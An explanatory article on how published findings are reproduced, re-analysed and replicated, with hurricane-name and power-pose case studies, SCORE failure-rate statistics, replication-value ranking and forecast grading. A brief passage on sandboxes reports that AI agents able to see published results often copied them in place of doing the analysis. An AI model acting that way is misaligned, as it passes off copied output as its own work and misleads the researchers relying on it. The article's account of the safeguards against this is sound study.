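# Checking Published Scientific Claims with AI Agents: Planning Replications, Re-running Analyses and Testing Alternative Explanations

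## What it means to check a published finding

Checking a published finding means having someone else test whether the evidence for it holds up. They may rerun the original analysis, analyse the same data differently, or collect new data. Until recently, people did all of this work themselves, and they did it rarely. Researchers now give parts of it to AI agents, which are language models that can open files, write programs and run them. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from psychology, economics and political science, where a finding usually rests on a statistical analysis of a data set that others can, in principle, obtain.

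Researchers have long used the terms for checking published findings inconsistently. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that campaigns for open research practices, ran several "reproducibility projects" that in fact collected new data. The center acknowledges this confusion in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) and now uses three terms. A reproduction repeats the same analysis on the same data. A robustness check applies a different but justifiable analysis to the same data to answer the same question. A replication tests the claim on independent data. An agent can reproduce a result by running the original code or by writing new code from the paper's description of its methods, which is called a re-implementation.

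### Four checks on one finding

In 2014 Jung and colleagues reported in the journal *PNAS* that hurricanes with more feminine names had killed more people. They proposed that people find feminine names less threatening and so take fewer precautions. They had coders rate the femininity of each name from 1 to 11, then fitted a regression (an equation that predicts deaths from features of the storm) to 92 US hurricanes.

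The easiest check is to run the original code on the original storm data and compare the output with the published tables. This can expose a missing file, a mistyped number or a result that depends on one version of the software, but not a mistake in the code, which will produce the same wrong number again.

Rebuilding the analysis is a stricter test. In *Hurricanes*, posted on GitHub, Bob O'Hara (oharar) fitted the published model with a different software package. He again found that feminine names were associated with more deaths among storms that did more damage and among storms with higher minimum pressure. So the paper described its method well enough for someone else to follow, and the result did not depend on one program. But a rebuild repeats every choice the paper describes, including any bad ones.

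O'Hara then questioned one of those choices. The published model assumed that deaths rise with property damage along a particular curve, but a plot of the model's errors suggested a different one. When O'Hara changed the curve, the effect of the name vanished, though it returned under another specification. O'Hara concluded that either the names matter or damage has a non-linear effect, and that choosing between the two takes expert judgement. O'Hara's own choice was damage. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) examined the same question systematically. They listed five decisions that any analyst of these data must make, such as which extreme storms to drop and how to measure femininity, and combined the reasonable options into 1,728 analyses. Most gave an estimate in the predicted direction, but only 37 supported the published result with statistical significance.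 A robustness check of this kind shows how much a conclusion depends on arbitrary choices, but it can't correct for unrepresentative data.

The remaining check is to test the claim on new data, which are hard to get for hurricanes. Gary Smith, an early critic of the study, tried this in Mind Matters' *Female Hurricanes* (2020). He kept only storms after 1978, because from 1953 to 1978 every hurricane had a female name and hurricanes were also deadlier. He then added tropical storms, Pacific storms, storms that never reached land and deaths outside the United States. In one of his two tallies, 210 female-named storms killed 36 people on average and 210 male-named storms killed 131. None of the differences was statistically significant. Smith's data overlap with the original set, so this is only partly a replication. The critics disagree about what went wrong in the original study. Smith thinks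 the all-female years are the biggest problem, but O'Hara added the year to the model, found that it made no difference and called the issue a red herring.

The hurricane result is therefore reproducible and very probably false. According to the Center for Open Science, a successful reproduction does not by itself imply a successful replication. A failed reproduction does not refute a claim either, since the claim may be true even if the researchers lost a file or described a step badly.

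### Reading the numbers

In a 2010 laboratory experiment, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap had 42 people hold either expansive "high-power" poses or contracted "low-power" ones. They reported that high-power poses raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol, made people more willing to gamble and made them feel more powerful. Fortune (2016) put the audience of Cuddy's TED talk on the idea in the tens of millions. Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran a similar experiment on 200 people, with a computer giving the instructions so the experimenter did not know who was holding which pose. High-power poses again made people feel more powerful, but had no significant effect on either hormone or on risk-taking.

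Ranehill and colleagues reported a *p-value* of .017 for feelings of power. If poses had no effect, about 17 in every 1,000 such experiments would show a gap between the groups at least as large as the one they saw. The p-value is not the probability that the claim is false. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below .05. When there is no real effect, one test in twenty will still meet that threshold, half of them in whichever direction the researcher predicted. So if names had no effect on deaths, about 43 of the 1,728 hurricane analyses should support the published claim by chance, and Simonsohn and colleagues found that 37 did.

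The *effect size* measures how large a difference is, which the p-value does not. People in high-power poses rated their feelings of power 0.245 points higher on a four-point scale. Dividing this difference by the spread of scores (the standard deviation) gives Cohen's d, here 0.34. Another common measure of effect size is Pearson's r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

A *confidence interval* gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The method for computing 95% intervals captures the true value 95% of the time. For feelings of power, the interval ran from 0.044 to 0.446, so the data are compatible with anything from a trivial effect to a fair-sized one. Testosterone was an estimated 4 picograms per millilitre lower after a high-power pose, the opposite of the predicted rise, with an interval from −9.8 to 1.6. That interval rules out a large rise but not a very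 small one.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Ranehill and colleagues calculated that 100 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting effects as large as Carney's, and with 200 they had more than 95%. But small published studies tend to overstate their effects, and by the standard formula a study of 200 people has only about an even chance of detecting an effect half as large. A failed replication with high power to detect the original effect size is therefore strong evidence against an effect that large, but much weaker evidence that there is no effect at all.

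### How a weak result gets into print

Carney later gave a frank account of the 2010 experiment, which Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author* reproduces in full. The team tested people in batches of roughly 25, 10, 7 and 5, and looked at the result after each. One version of the test on risk-taking gave p = .052 and another gave .05, and the team reported the smaller. They also asked several questions about feelings of power and kept the ones that "worked". Carney says checking along the way felt like saving money at the time. These choices are examples of *analytic flexibility*. Each is defensible on its own, but together they make a significant result much more likely to occur by chance. Credé and Phillips (2017), in *Revisiting the Power Pose Effect*, re-analysed the original data with different rules for outliers, outcome measures and control variables, and found that the hormone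 effects depended heavily on those decisions.

Replications can have inflated false-positive rates too. Ranehill and colleagues planned for 100 people, looked at the results and then recruited 100 more. Stopping after the first 100 if the result is significant, and otherwise testing again with all 200, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%. This hardly matters for their null results on hormones, but it slightly weakens the evidence for the one effect they did confirm.

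*Publication bias* is selection among whole studies. Journals prefer positive and novel results, and authors often leave their other results unpublished, so the published record is a skewed sample of the work done. Carney, Cuddy and Yap answered the failed replication by reviewing 33 successful studies of posture. Simmons and Simonsohn (2017) replied that the count means little until one accounts for selective reporting, and their analysis of the p-values in those studies helped to change Carney's mind. Cuddy still defends the work. Her website describes a second early experiment on feelings of power that the team dropped because an editor thought it "just another replication". If that account is right, selection hid a positive result too. It is also plausible that part of the claim holds, since the website Clearer Thinking later randomly assigned 1,002 people to poses and found small but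 real effects on mood. Anyone checking "power posing" first has to settle whether the claim is about hormones or feelings.

The usual remedy for flexibility is *preregistration*. Before the results are known, the researcher records a dated plan that states the data, the analysis and the rule for success. This stops the researcher from choosing the test after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the chosen test the right one. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that when several valid analyses disagree, preregistering one means choosing it blindly, and they suggest preregistering the whole set.

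Re-analysis cannot reveal some faults in a study, even when it reproduces the result exactly. Carney's participants learned immediately whether they had won their gamble, and winning can raise testosterone. If expansive poses led more people to gamble, more of them would win, and the hormone result might not be a direct effect of posture.

### The replication crisis and the SCORE programme

Psychologists rarely discussed how to replicate a study before the early 2010s, according to FORRT's guide *Understanding Replications and Reproductions*. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, conducted by the normal standards of the field, that appeared to show people sensing future events. Many colleagues concluded that something was wrong with the standards. The same year, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed how undisclosed choices in collecting and analysing data could make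 almost anything look statistically significant. In 2012 scientists at the drug company Amgen reported that they could confirm only 6 of 53 landmark preclinical cancer studies. In 2015 a large collaboration reported that it had repeated 100 psychology experiments and that a little over a third gave a significant result again.

These projects were slow and expensive, and each covered one field. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted something that would scale, so in 2019 it began funding SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). The Center for Open Science's *SCORE* describes the aim as building algorithms that assign confidence scores to research claims, so that people would know which claims to examine more closely. That requires a large set of claims with known outcomes to compare the scores against.

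The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a project in which about 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields including criminology, education, finance and sociology. Two human teams forecast which claims would replicate. repliCATS used structured group discussions of each claim, and Replication Markets had people bet on outcomes. Three other teams built automated forecasters, one of them a betting market populated by bots.

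Other researchers then supplied the outcomes, through three kinds of test:

- For reproduction, they drew a sample of 600 papers and repeated the analysis in the 143 for which they could get data.
- For robustness, they took 100 papers and gave each to at least five independent analysts, who chose their own methods.
- For replication, they tested 274 claims from 164 papers on new data, and about half of the papers held up.

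The results of the three tests were only modestly correlated, so the hurricane paper's mixed record is not surprising. SCORE is a limited guide to current research because its papers predate many journals' rules on sharing data and code, and all come from the quantitative social and behavioural sciences.

### Why researchers want to automate the work

SCORE took hundreds of specialists about seven years to test a few hundred papers. The US National Science Foundation counted 3.3 million new science and engineering articles in 2022. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) write in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* that human checking in general takes hundreds of trained people to cover a negligible fraction of the literature.

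AI is also increasing the amount of work that needs checking. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that automated methods often produce hypotheses, analyses and claims faster than anyone can independently examine them. Some survey evidence supports this. In *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to experiments and validation. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, of 637 scientists, about 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted to later stages over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output.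 These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent heavy users of AI.

An *agent*, in this work, is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a goal, takes an action such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. An agent asked to re-run a paper's code might read the instructions, start the script, get an error about a missing library, install it, try again and then compare the output with the paper's tables. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the *scaffold*, turns that text into actions and gives the model its tools, memory and standing instructions. Claude Code and Codex are examples. The scaffold can matter a good deal. Kohler and colleagues found that the same model rebuilt analyses better in one scaffold than in another.

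A *sandbox* is a closed-off computing environment that limits which files and websites an agent can reach. It protects the computer, and in this field it also helps keep the test valid by preventing agents from seeing the published results. In early trials by Kohler and colleagues, agents that could see those results often copied them. In the final design, each agent had a workspace with the data, a description of the methods and blank tables to fill in. The rules barred agents from looking for the paper or the original code, and the team searched the logs afterwards for breaches.

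### The steps of a check, in order

A full check has eight steps. Many checks skip some of them, most often because the authors' data are not available.

1. Choose a claim that is worth the effort, and pin it down as a *focal claim*: one statement tied to one statistical result.
2. Write the plan, including the *success criterion*, the rule that decides in advance what will count as support.
3. Re-run the authors' code from the *replication package*, the data, code and instructions deposited with the paper.
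4. Look for errors in the paper, code and data, and separate the real ones from false alarms.
5. Rebuild the analysis from the paper's description, without the authors' code.
6. Test the claim on new data.
7. Judge the outcome against the criterion in the plan.
8. Try other defensible analyses, and look for other explanations of the result.

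## Where published findings fail most often

Choosing which claims to check requires knowing how often claims fail, and whether the failures are concentrated in particular fields, journals or kinds of study. The widest evidence comes from SCORE. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. All were positive results from quantitative papers in 54 journals. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance, and the teams used the original materials where they could get them.

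### Failure rates on new data

Of the individual claims, 55.1% gave a significant result with the same pattern as the original. Some papers supplied several claims, and the rate is 49.3% if each paper counts once (95% interval, 43.8% to 54.7%). Other definitions of success gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so "about half" is a rough figure.

Most of the failures were null results, but for 9.7% of papers the replication found a significant result with a pattern opposite to the original. When the true effect is zero, that happens in about one test in forty, so chance can explain at most about a quarter of these cases. In the rest, either the two studies differed in some important way or one of them had a flaw that biased its result in one direction.

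Effects also shrank, with the median Pearson's r falling from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. The share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for (r²) fell by 82%, from about 6% to about 1%. By the standard formula, a study needs about 120 people for an 80% chance of detecting an r of 0.25, and about 780 for an r of 0.10. A replication planned around the published effect will often be far too small.

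Tyner and colleagues found no clear difference between fields:

| Field | Papers replicated | Significant again, same pattern | Median r, original | Median r, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
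| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The samples are too small to rank the six fields. If all six had the same underlying rate, gaps at least as wide as those observed would appear about three times in four (p = .76). Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, put the 95% interval at 32% to 86% for education and 28% to 64% for economics.

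Earlier projects give different rankings, partly because they used different methods. In the 2015 psychology project, 36% of 97 significant results replicated, with rates of 25% in social psychology and about 50% in cognitive psychology. A 2016 project replicated 11 of 18 laboratory experiments in economics. In *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (2026), Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues consider both projects underpowered because they did not fully allow for inflated effects in the original studies. Across the large social science projects, they put the replication rate at roughly 50% and replicated effects at roughly half their original size.

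Laboratory biology looks no better, and possibly worse. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. The team could find public data from which to calculate an effect size for only 4 of the 193. The companion paper, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021), covers 158 effects from the 50 completed experiments. The median replicated effect was 85% smaller than the original, and 46% of the effects that the team could score on five criteria met at least three.

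The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a network of more than 50 laboratories, repeated experiments by Brazilian biomedical researchers that used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measure of gene activity or a maze test of anxiety in rodents. In 2025 it reported replication rates of 15% to 45%, depending on the criterion, for 47 experiments with at least one valid replication. The rates from both biology projects cover only the experiments that someone managed to repeat, and nobody knows whether the rest would have replicated more or less often.

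No one knows what the replication rate should be. Rubin, in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, points out that calling a rate "low" requires a benchmark, and that exploratory research ought to produce more dead ends than research that informs policy. Tyner and colleagues agree that the optimal rate is unknown, and think the real problem is overconfidence in single published results.

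### Failure rates on the original data

In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) checked published results against the papers' own data. They looked for the original data behind 600 papers and obtained them for 146 (24.3%). For some of the others, they could rebuild the data set from its source, such as a public survey. They assessed 145 papers, though the Center for Open Science's announcement gives 143. In 52.6% of the papers assessed, every reported number came out the same. In 72.1%, the results were at least close, meaning within 15% of the original figures and within .05 of the original p-value.

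The rates depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with:

| Material available | Papers (rounded) | Exactly reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Authors' data only | 22 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Original source data only | 40 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

The bottom row is hard to interpret because an analyst who starts from a public survey has to guess how the authors recoded answers and dropped cases. A wrong guess looks the same as an error in the paper.

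The same weak spot appeared in more recent work. The Institute for Replication, which coordinates reproductions of published papers, had 67 teams check 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report full reproducibility in 58.2% of cases when teams started from the authors' final, cleaned data set, and in 28.4% when they started from the raw data.

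Missing files explain only part of that gap. Raw data were fully available for 46.3% of articles, and cleaning scripts for the same share. By these percentages, 31 of the 67 reports had complete raw data and 19 reproduced the article fully from it, so at least 12 teams had all the raw data and still fell short. Researchers have a lot of freedom in the steps between raw and final data, such as excluding participants and constructing variables, and readers see very little of those steps.

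A field's record on one kind of check is a poor guide to its record on another. Authors' data were available for 54.1% of papers in political science and 39.2% in economics, against 14.5% in the other four fields combined. The rate of exact reproduction was about two-thirds in economics and political science, compared with 38.2% in the other fields. In Abatayo and colleagues' combined analysis, education had the highest replication rate and the lowest reproduction rate, while economics had the lowest replication rate and nearly the highest reproduction rate.

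### What journal data rules changed

In 2014, 27 political science journals committed to requiring authors to make their data available. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, sampled 384 quantitative papers published between 2010 and 2025 in the field's three leading journals and used an automated workflow to re-run the authors' code. They counted a paper as fully reproducible if the re-run matched every coefficient in its main regression tables. They estimate that 29.6% of papers were fully reproducible before the journals adopted the new rules and 79.8% afterwards.

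Most of the change was in whether the files existed. Of the 147 papers that failed, 109 had no replication package and 24 relied on data that the authors could not share. Among the 251 papers with usable data and code, 237 (94.4%) reproduced fully. This is much higher than the 75% that Miske and colleagues found for papers with data and code, but Xu and Yang's test was easier. They compared only the coefficients, while Miske and colleagues also compared quantities such as sample sizes and p-values. Xu and Yang's software also repaired faults such as broken file paths, which kept ten papers from failing.

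Xu and Yang credit the rules, above all verification, in which the journal or a contractor runs the code before publication. The rules very probably helped, since authors rarely posted packages before journals required them. But this is a before-and-after comparison, without a group of journals that kept the old rules over the same years. It also does little to separate the effect of verification from that of the simpler requirement to deposit files. The *American Journal of Political Science* had outside verification from 2015 and reached 84.4%. The *Journal of Politics* expected deposits from 2015 and began verifying only around 2021, but it still reached 81.2% over the whole later period.

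Miske and colleagues found data for 16.0% of papers in journals with no rule on data sharing and 87.5% of papers in journals that required it. When they had the data, they exactly reproduced 40.3% of papers from journals without a rule and between 65% and 72% of papers from journals with one. They treat this second comparison as only suggestive (p = .023) because they devised it after the main study.

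The share of SCORE's 62 journals that required data sharing rose from 27.4% in 2018 to 51.6% by mid-2025. But checkers will still be unable to attempt a reproduction of many older papers outside economics and political science.

### How many significant results are true

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis set out the usual way to estimate this in 2005, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. It takes three inputs: the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the power of the studies, and the significance threshold. The share of significant results that are true is then:

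(power × share true) ÷ (power × share true + threshold × share false)

If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and each is tested with 50% power at the 5% significance threshold, the tests will on average detect 50 of the true hypotheses and give a significant result for 45 of the 900 false ones. So 50 of the 95 positive results, or 53%, are true. If 25% of the hypotheses are true and power is 80%, there are 200 true positives and 37.5 false ones, and the share of positive results that are true rises to 84%.

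These figures hold only if researchers run one test and report it honestly. Ioannidis added a term for bias, the share of would-be null results that are published as positive. If that share is a tenth, the 53% falls to 30% and the 84% falls to 65%.

A replication rate can't show what share of published positive results are true, because it also depends on how often replications detect the true ones, and nobody has measured either quantity directly. If 53% of positive results are true and replications detect 90% of the true ones, about 49% of replications will succeed. The rate is also about 49% if 84% are true but replications detect only 58% of them because the real effects are smaller than the published ones.

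The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues for something like the second picture in Replication Index's *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences*. He used the spread in strength of 222 significant results from the 2015 psychology project and SCORE to estimate that 48% of all the tests researchers had run, including unpublished ones, were significant. Tests of false hypotheses pass a 5% threshold only 5% of the time, so if 48% of all tests pass, at most about 6% of the significant results can be false positives. Because the 48% estimate is uncertain, that limit could be as high as 26%.

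Valen Johnson and colleagues had earlier estimated that about half of the positive results in the 2015 project were false. Their model implied that only about 7 in every 100 hypotheses psychologists test are true. Schimmack thinks this figure rests on a sample that is too small and unrepresentative. Both Johnson's group and Schimmack count a claim as false only if the effect is exactly zero, so a "true" claim can describe an effect too small to matter.

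### Which features go with failure

Weak original evidence is the best-supported warning sign. If a study reports p = .05 and its estimate is exactly right, an identical study has a 50% chance of reaching significance again. That chance rises to about 80% at p = .005 and 91% at p = .001. Published estimates are usually too high, so the real chances are lower. In the 2015 project, 2 of the 11 results with an original p-value above .04 replicated, compared with 20 of the 32 below .001.

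Replication Index reports that replication rates rose with the strength of the evidence across both projects, but fell short of what Schimmack expected. He expected 54% of the barely significant results and more than 90% of the very strong ones to replicate. Of the 36 strongest results, with estimates more than six times their standard error, 27 (75%) replicated.

Sample size on its own is a weak predictor of whether a finding will replicate. In the 2015 project, studies with larger samples were slightly less likely to replicate (a correlation of about −0.15). One likely reason is that researchers use small samples where they expect large effects, as in much of cognitive psychology. It makes more sense to ask whether the sample was large enough to detect the effect. When a study with 50% power reaches significance, it overstates the true effect by about 40% on average, and at 20% power the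 estimate is more than double the true effect.

SCORE has some indirect evidence on this. Where teams collected new data, mostly in psychology and business, the median effect fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Where they used existing data that the original studies had not, it fell from 0.13 to 0.10. The replication effects were similar even though the published effects were far apart, as one would expect if the large published effects were inflated. The two groups also differ in subject and method, so sample size may not be the cause.

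Surprising results should fail more often, because a surprising hypothesis is one that people thought unlikely, and a positive result for an unlikely hypothesis is much more likely to be false. The direct evidence is limited to a modest relationship from one project in one field. In the 2015 psychology replication project, raters judged how surprising each finding was, and their ratings had a correlation of about −0.24 with replication success.

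An interaction is a claim that one effect depends on something else. For example, the hurricane paper reported that feminine names went with more deaths among the more damaging storms. In the 2015 project, 8 of 37 interactions replicated, against 23 of 49 simpler effects. One reason is that interactions are harder to detect. In an experiment with two factors and equal groups, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect (the effect of one factor averaged over the other), so detecting one of the same size takes four times as many people. The counts come only from psychology, but the arithmetic applies to any field.

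Undocumented data cleaning is the best-supported predictor of failed reproduction. In the *Psychological Science* project, 14 of the 16 packages with a clear README file (the instructions that accompany the data and code) were fully reproducible from the final data set. The rate was 48.3% for packages with an unclear README and 50.0% for those with none. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the groups are small and that careful people may write both better instructions and better code. These figures don't show whether poor documentation also predicts failure on new data. Abatayo and colleagues found that the other possible signs of credibility they examined were barely related to how well claims held up, with a median correlation of 0.08, ignoring sign. The Center for Open Science concludes that broadly applicable shortcuts are unlikely.

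### What a failed replication leaves open

Critics of these projects object that a claim can be true even if a replication fails, and Tyner and colleagues agree. One reason is regression to the mean. A result published because it crossed a threshold was, on average, helped a little by chance, so a replication will tend to find a smaller effect even if the effect is real. Projects that replicate only positive results will tend to see this drop because of how they select studies.

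Replications can also be too small to detect a weaker effect than the published one, as in the power-pose case. The SCORE replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the published effects, but a replication of the median size, 545 observations, has only about a 65% chance of finding an r of 0.10. *Evaluation of replication success*, a reanalysis of the SCORE data, concludes that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. It combined each pair, correcting for bias in the original, and rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of cases. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original, so many effects that failed to replicate probably exist but are small.

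A failed replication may also have tested something different from the original study. One of the strong results in Schimmack's set came from a study of plumbing firms that chose names beginning with A or a number in order to appear first in the Yellow Pages. A replication in 2020 found no effect, but by then people were using Google instead. Schimmack had two language models score how closely each replication of a very strong result matched the original. Of the 24 close matches, 21 succeeded, compared with 6 of the 12 looser ones. The numbers are small, and the models scored the matches from the replication reports, so the outcomes may have influenced the scores.

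Changed circumstances explain replication failures in general much less well. Replication Index argues that if trivial differences in setting could wipe out an effect, original studies would often fail too, and journals would be full of null results. But in the SCORE papers where coders recorded every claim, 89.6% of the 3,066 results were significant. The replication rates make it hard to believe that the effects are that sturdy, so authors and journals are probably filtering out the failures.

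A failed replication should still lower confidence in a claim, by an amount that depends on how good the replication was. Holzmeister and colleagues cite an estimate for the 2015 psychology project in which a typical claim had a 56% chance of being true before replication. A successful replication raised that to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to 6%. The 6% figure assumes a replication that would rarely miss a true effect. If the replication had only 65% power, a failure would leave the claim with about a 31% chance of being true.

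## Predicting which claims will fail and choosing what to check

A team that can afford ten replications may have a thousand claims to choose from. It has to weigh how much depends on each claim, how doubtful the claim is and how much a check would cost.

### Ranking the queue

Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding what to replicate*, defined the replication value of a claim as the most that anyone could expect to gain by replicating it. It rises with the value of being certain about the claim and with the present uncertainty. Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, then proposed a formula that needs only public information:

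replication value = citations ÷ (age of the paper in years + 1) × 1 ÷ √(sample size)

The score uses citations per year as a proxy for value, assuming that researchers mostly cite work that affects their own decisions. It adds 1 to the paper's age to avoid dividing by zero for new papers. Sample size is a proxy for uncertainty. Precision increases with the square root of the sample size, so an otherwise identical study with four times as many people gets half the score.

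The table applies the formula to three invented claims. The last two columns, also invented, add the cost of a check.

| Claim | Citations | Age (years) | Sample | Replication value | Days to check | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A breathing exercise raises exam marks | 90 | 8 | 64 | 10 × 0.125 = 1.25 | 50 | 0.025 |
| Losing a job makes people less likely to vote | 400 | 9 | 2,500 | 40 × 0.02 = 0.80 | 5 | 0.160 |
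| Slow music makes shoppers linger | 12 | 3 | 25 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.60 | 20 | 0.030 |

The breathing study ranks first by replication value because it is fairly well cited and has a small sample, but it ranks last when cost is included. Replicating it requires recruiting new students, while checking the voting claim requires only another existing survey.

Isager and colleagues leave cost out of the formula and consider it after scoring. They suggest gathering candidates, scoring them all, and closely inspecting the highest scorers for cost and for whether the planned study could settle the question. The team then picks one, or gathers more candidates if none is suitable. A team that inspected only the top claim in the table would miss how little the voting claim costs to check. Dividing the score by cost avoids this, but it assumes that a score of 1.2 is worth twice a score of 0.6, and Isager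 and colleagues aim only to rank claims in the right order.

The evidence for the formula is preliminary. Isager and colleagues compared 167 psychology studies that had been replicated with 4,071 studies from published meta-analyses. The median replication value was 1.01 for the replicated studies and 0.22 for the others. So the formula tends to give higher values to the studies researchers chose to replicate, but nobody knows whether those were good choices. The citation counts also date from 2020, after the replications, which may have drawn some of the citations. Isager and colleagues do not recommend using the formula until it has been validated further.

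Both stand-ins have weaknesses. Citations miss most of a claim's effect on clinics, schools and governments. In *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, Bekkers proposes ranking claims by their impact on society, how severely the original study tested them and how much a replication would teach. Sample size is a poor measure of uncertainty because it barely predicts, on its own, whether a finding will replicate. Isager and colleagues define uncertainty as the probability of being wrong about the claim, so a forecast of whether it will replicate would be a more direct measure, if anyone can make a good one.

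### Grading a forecast

A forecaster gives each claim a score from 0 to 1, the estimated chance that it will replicate. The simplest way to grade the forecasts is by *accuracy*, the share of claims for which the score fell on the right side of 0.5. Accuracy can overstate a forecaster's skill. If 60% of claims fail, predicting failure every time gives 60% accuracy.

The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures only how well the scores rank the claims. It is the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated got a higher score than a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

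The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails. Forecasting 0.5 for every claim always gives a score of 0.25, the usual benchmark for a forecaster who knows nothing.

The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

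- *Uncertainty* is the difficulty of the task. If a share r of the claims replicates, it equals r × (1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 when half of them do.
- *Resolution* is how far the forecasts separate claims that replicate from claims that fail. To compute it, group the claims by score and average the squared distance between each group's replication rate and the overall rate.
- *Calibration error* is the average squared gap between the scores in a group and that group's actual replication rate.

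Suppose 50 of 100 claims replicate. A forecaster gives half the claims a 0.7 probability of replicating and the other half 0.3, and 35 of the first group and 15 of the second replicate. Uncertainty is 0.25, resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and calibration error is zero, so the Brier score is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0 = 0.21. A bolder forecaster gives the same two groups 0.9 and 0.1. Resolution is still 0.04, but calibration error is now also 0.04, so the Brier score is 0.25, the same as for a forecaster who gives every claim 0.5. Resolution is the part of the score that matters for ranking claims, and it is the same for both forecasters, so a replication team would choose the same claims to check whichever forecaster it used.

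### Forecasts from wording and from p-values

In 2020 Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi, then at Northwestern University, tried to predict from the wording of papers whether their findings would replicate. Uzzi reasoned that researchers' unconscious worries may show in their writing (Kellogg Insight, *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research*, 2020). The team mapped how often words occur near each other in two million abstracts, then trained a model on the full text of 96 psychology papers with known replication outcomes. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, describes three versions, which used the prose, the reported statistics or both. On 317 other replications, their accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 0.78.

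Kellogg Insight reports that human prediction markets are 71% to 85% accurate, but they take months to produce a prediction, while the model takes minutes. About 60% of the training papers had failed to replicate, so always predicting failure would be about 60% accurate on a similar set of papers, only slightly below the lower end of the model's range.

Youyou, Yang and Uzzi trained a model on 388 replicated studies and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found that some papers appeared more than once in the training data. Duplicates can make a model look more accurate than it is, because the same paper may be used for both training and testing. They also found that the model's predictions correlated with features such as language style, which have no causal link to whether a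 finding replicates.

A much simpler forecast uses only the p-value. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, first estimated how large the true effects in a field tend to be, correcting for publication bias. They then calculated the average chance that a result with a given p-value would replicate, weighting each possible true effect by how likely it was to have produced that result. A result with p = .05 had a 10% to 25% chance of reaching significance again in a replication of the same size, depending on the field. That chance would be 50% if published estimates were exactly right. At p = .01, the estimated chance was 23% to 40%.

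They tested the method on 70 findings that researchers had already bet on in prediction markets. The p-value forecasts and the markets did about equally well, with Brier scores of 0.216 and 0.220. The p-values did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226), worse in a set of social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature* (0.217 against 0.190), and the same in psychology (0.243). The psychology score is poor. If those findings replicated at the 36% rate of the whole 2015 project, giving each one a 36% chance would have scored 0.23. Still, any more elaborate system should beat the p-value forecast, which needs only one published number.

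### Human and machine forecasts in SCORE

SCORE's two human teams, Replication Markets and repliCATS, forecast the replicability of 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used market prices as forecasts, so a contract that paid $1 if a claim replicated and traded at 70 cents implied a 70% chance of replication. The repliCATS team combined the individual estimates from each discussion group.

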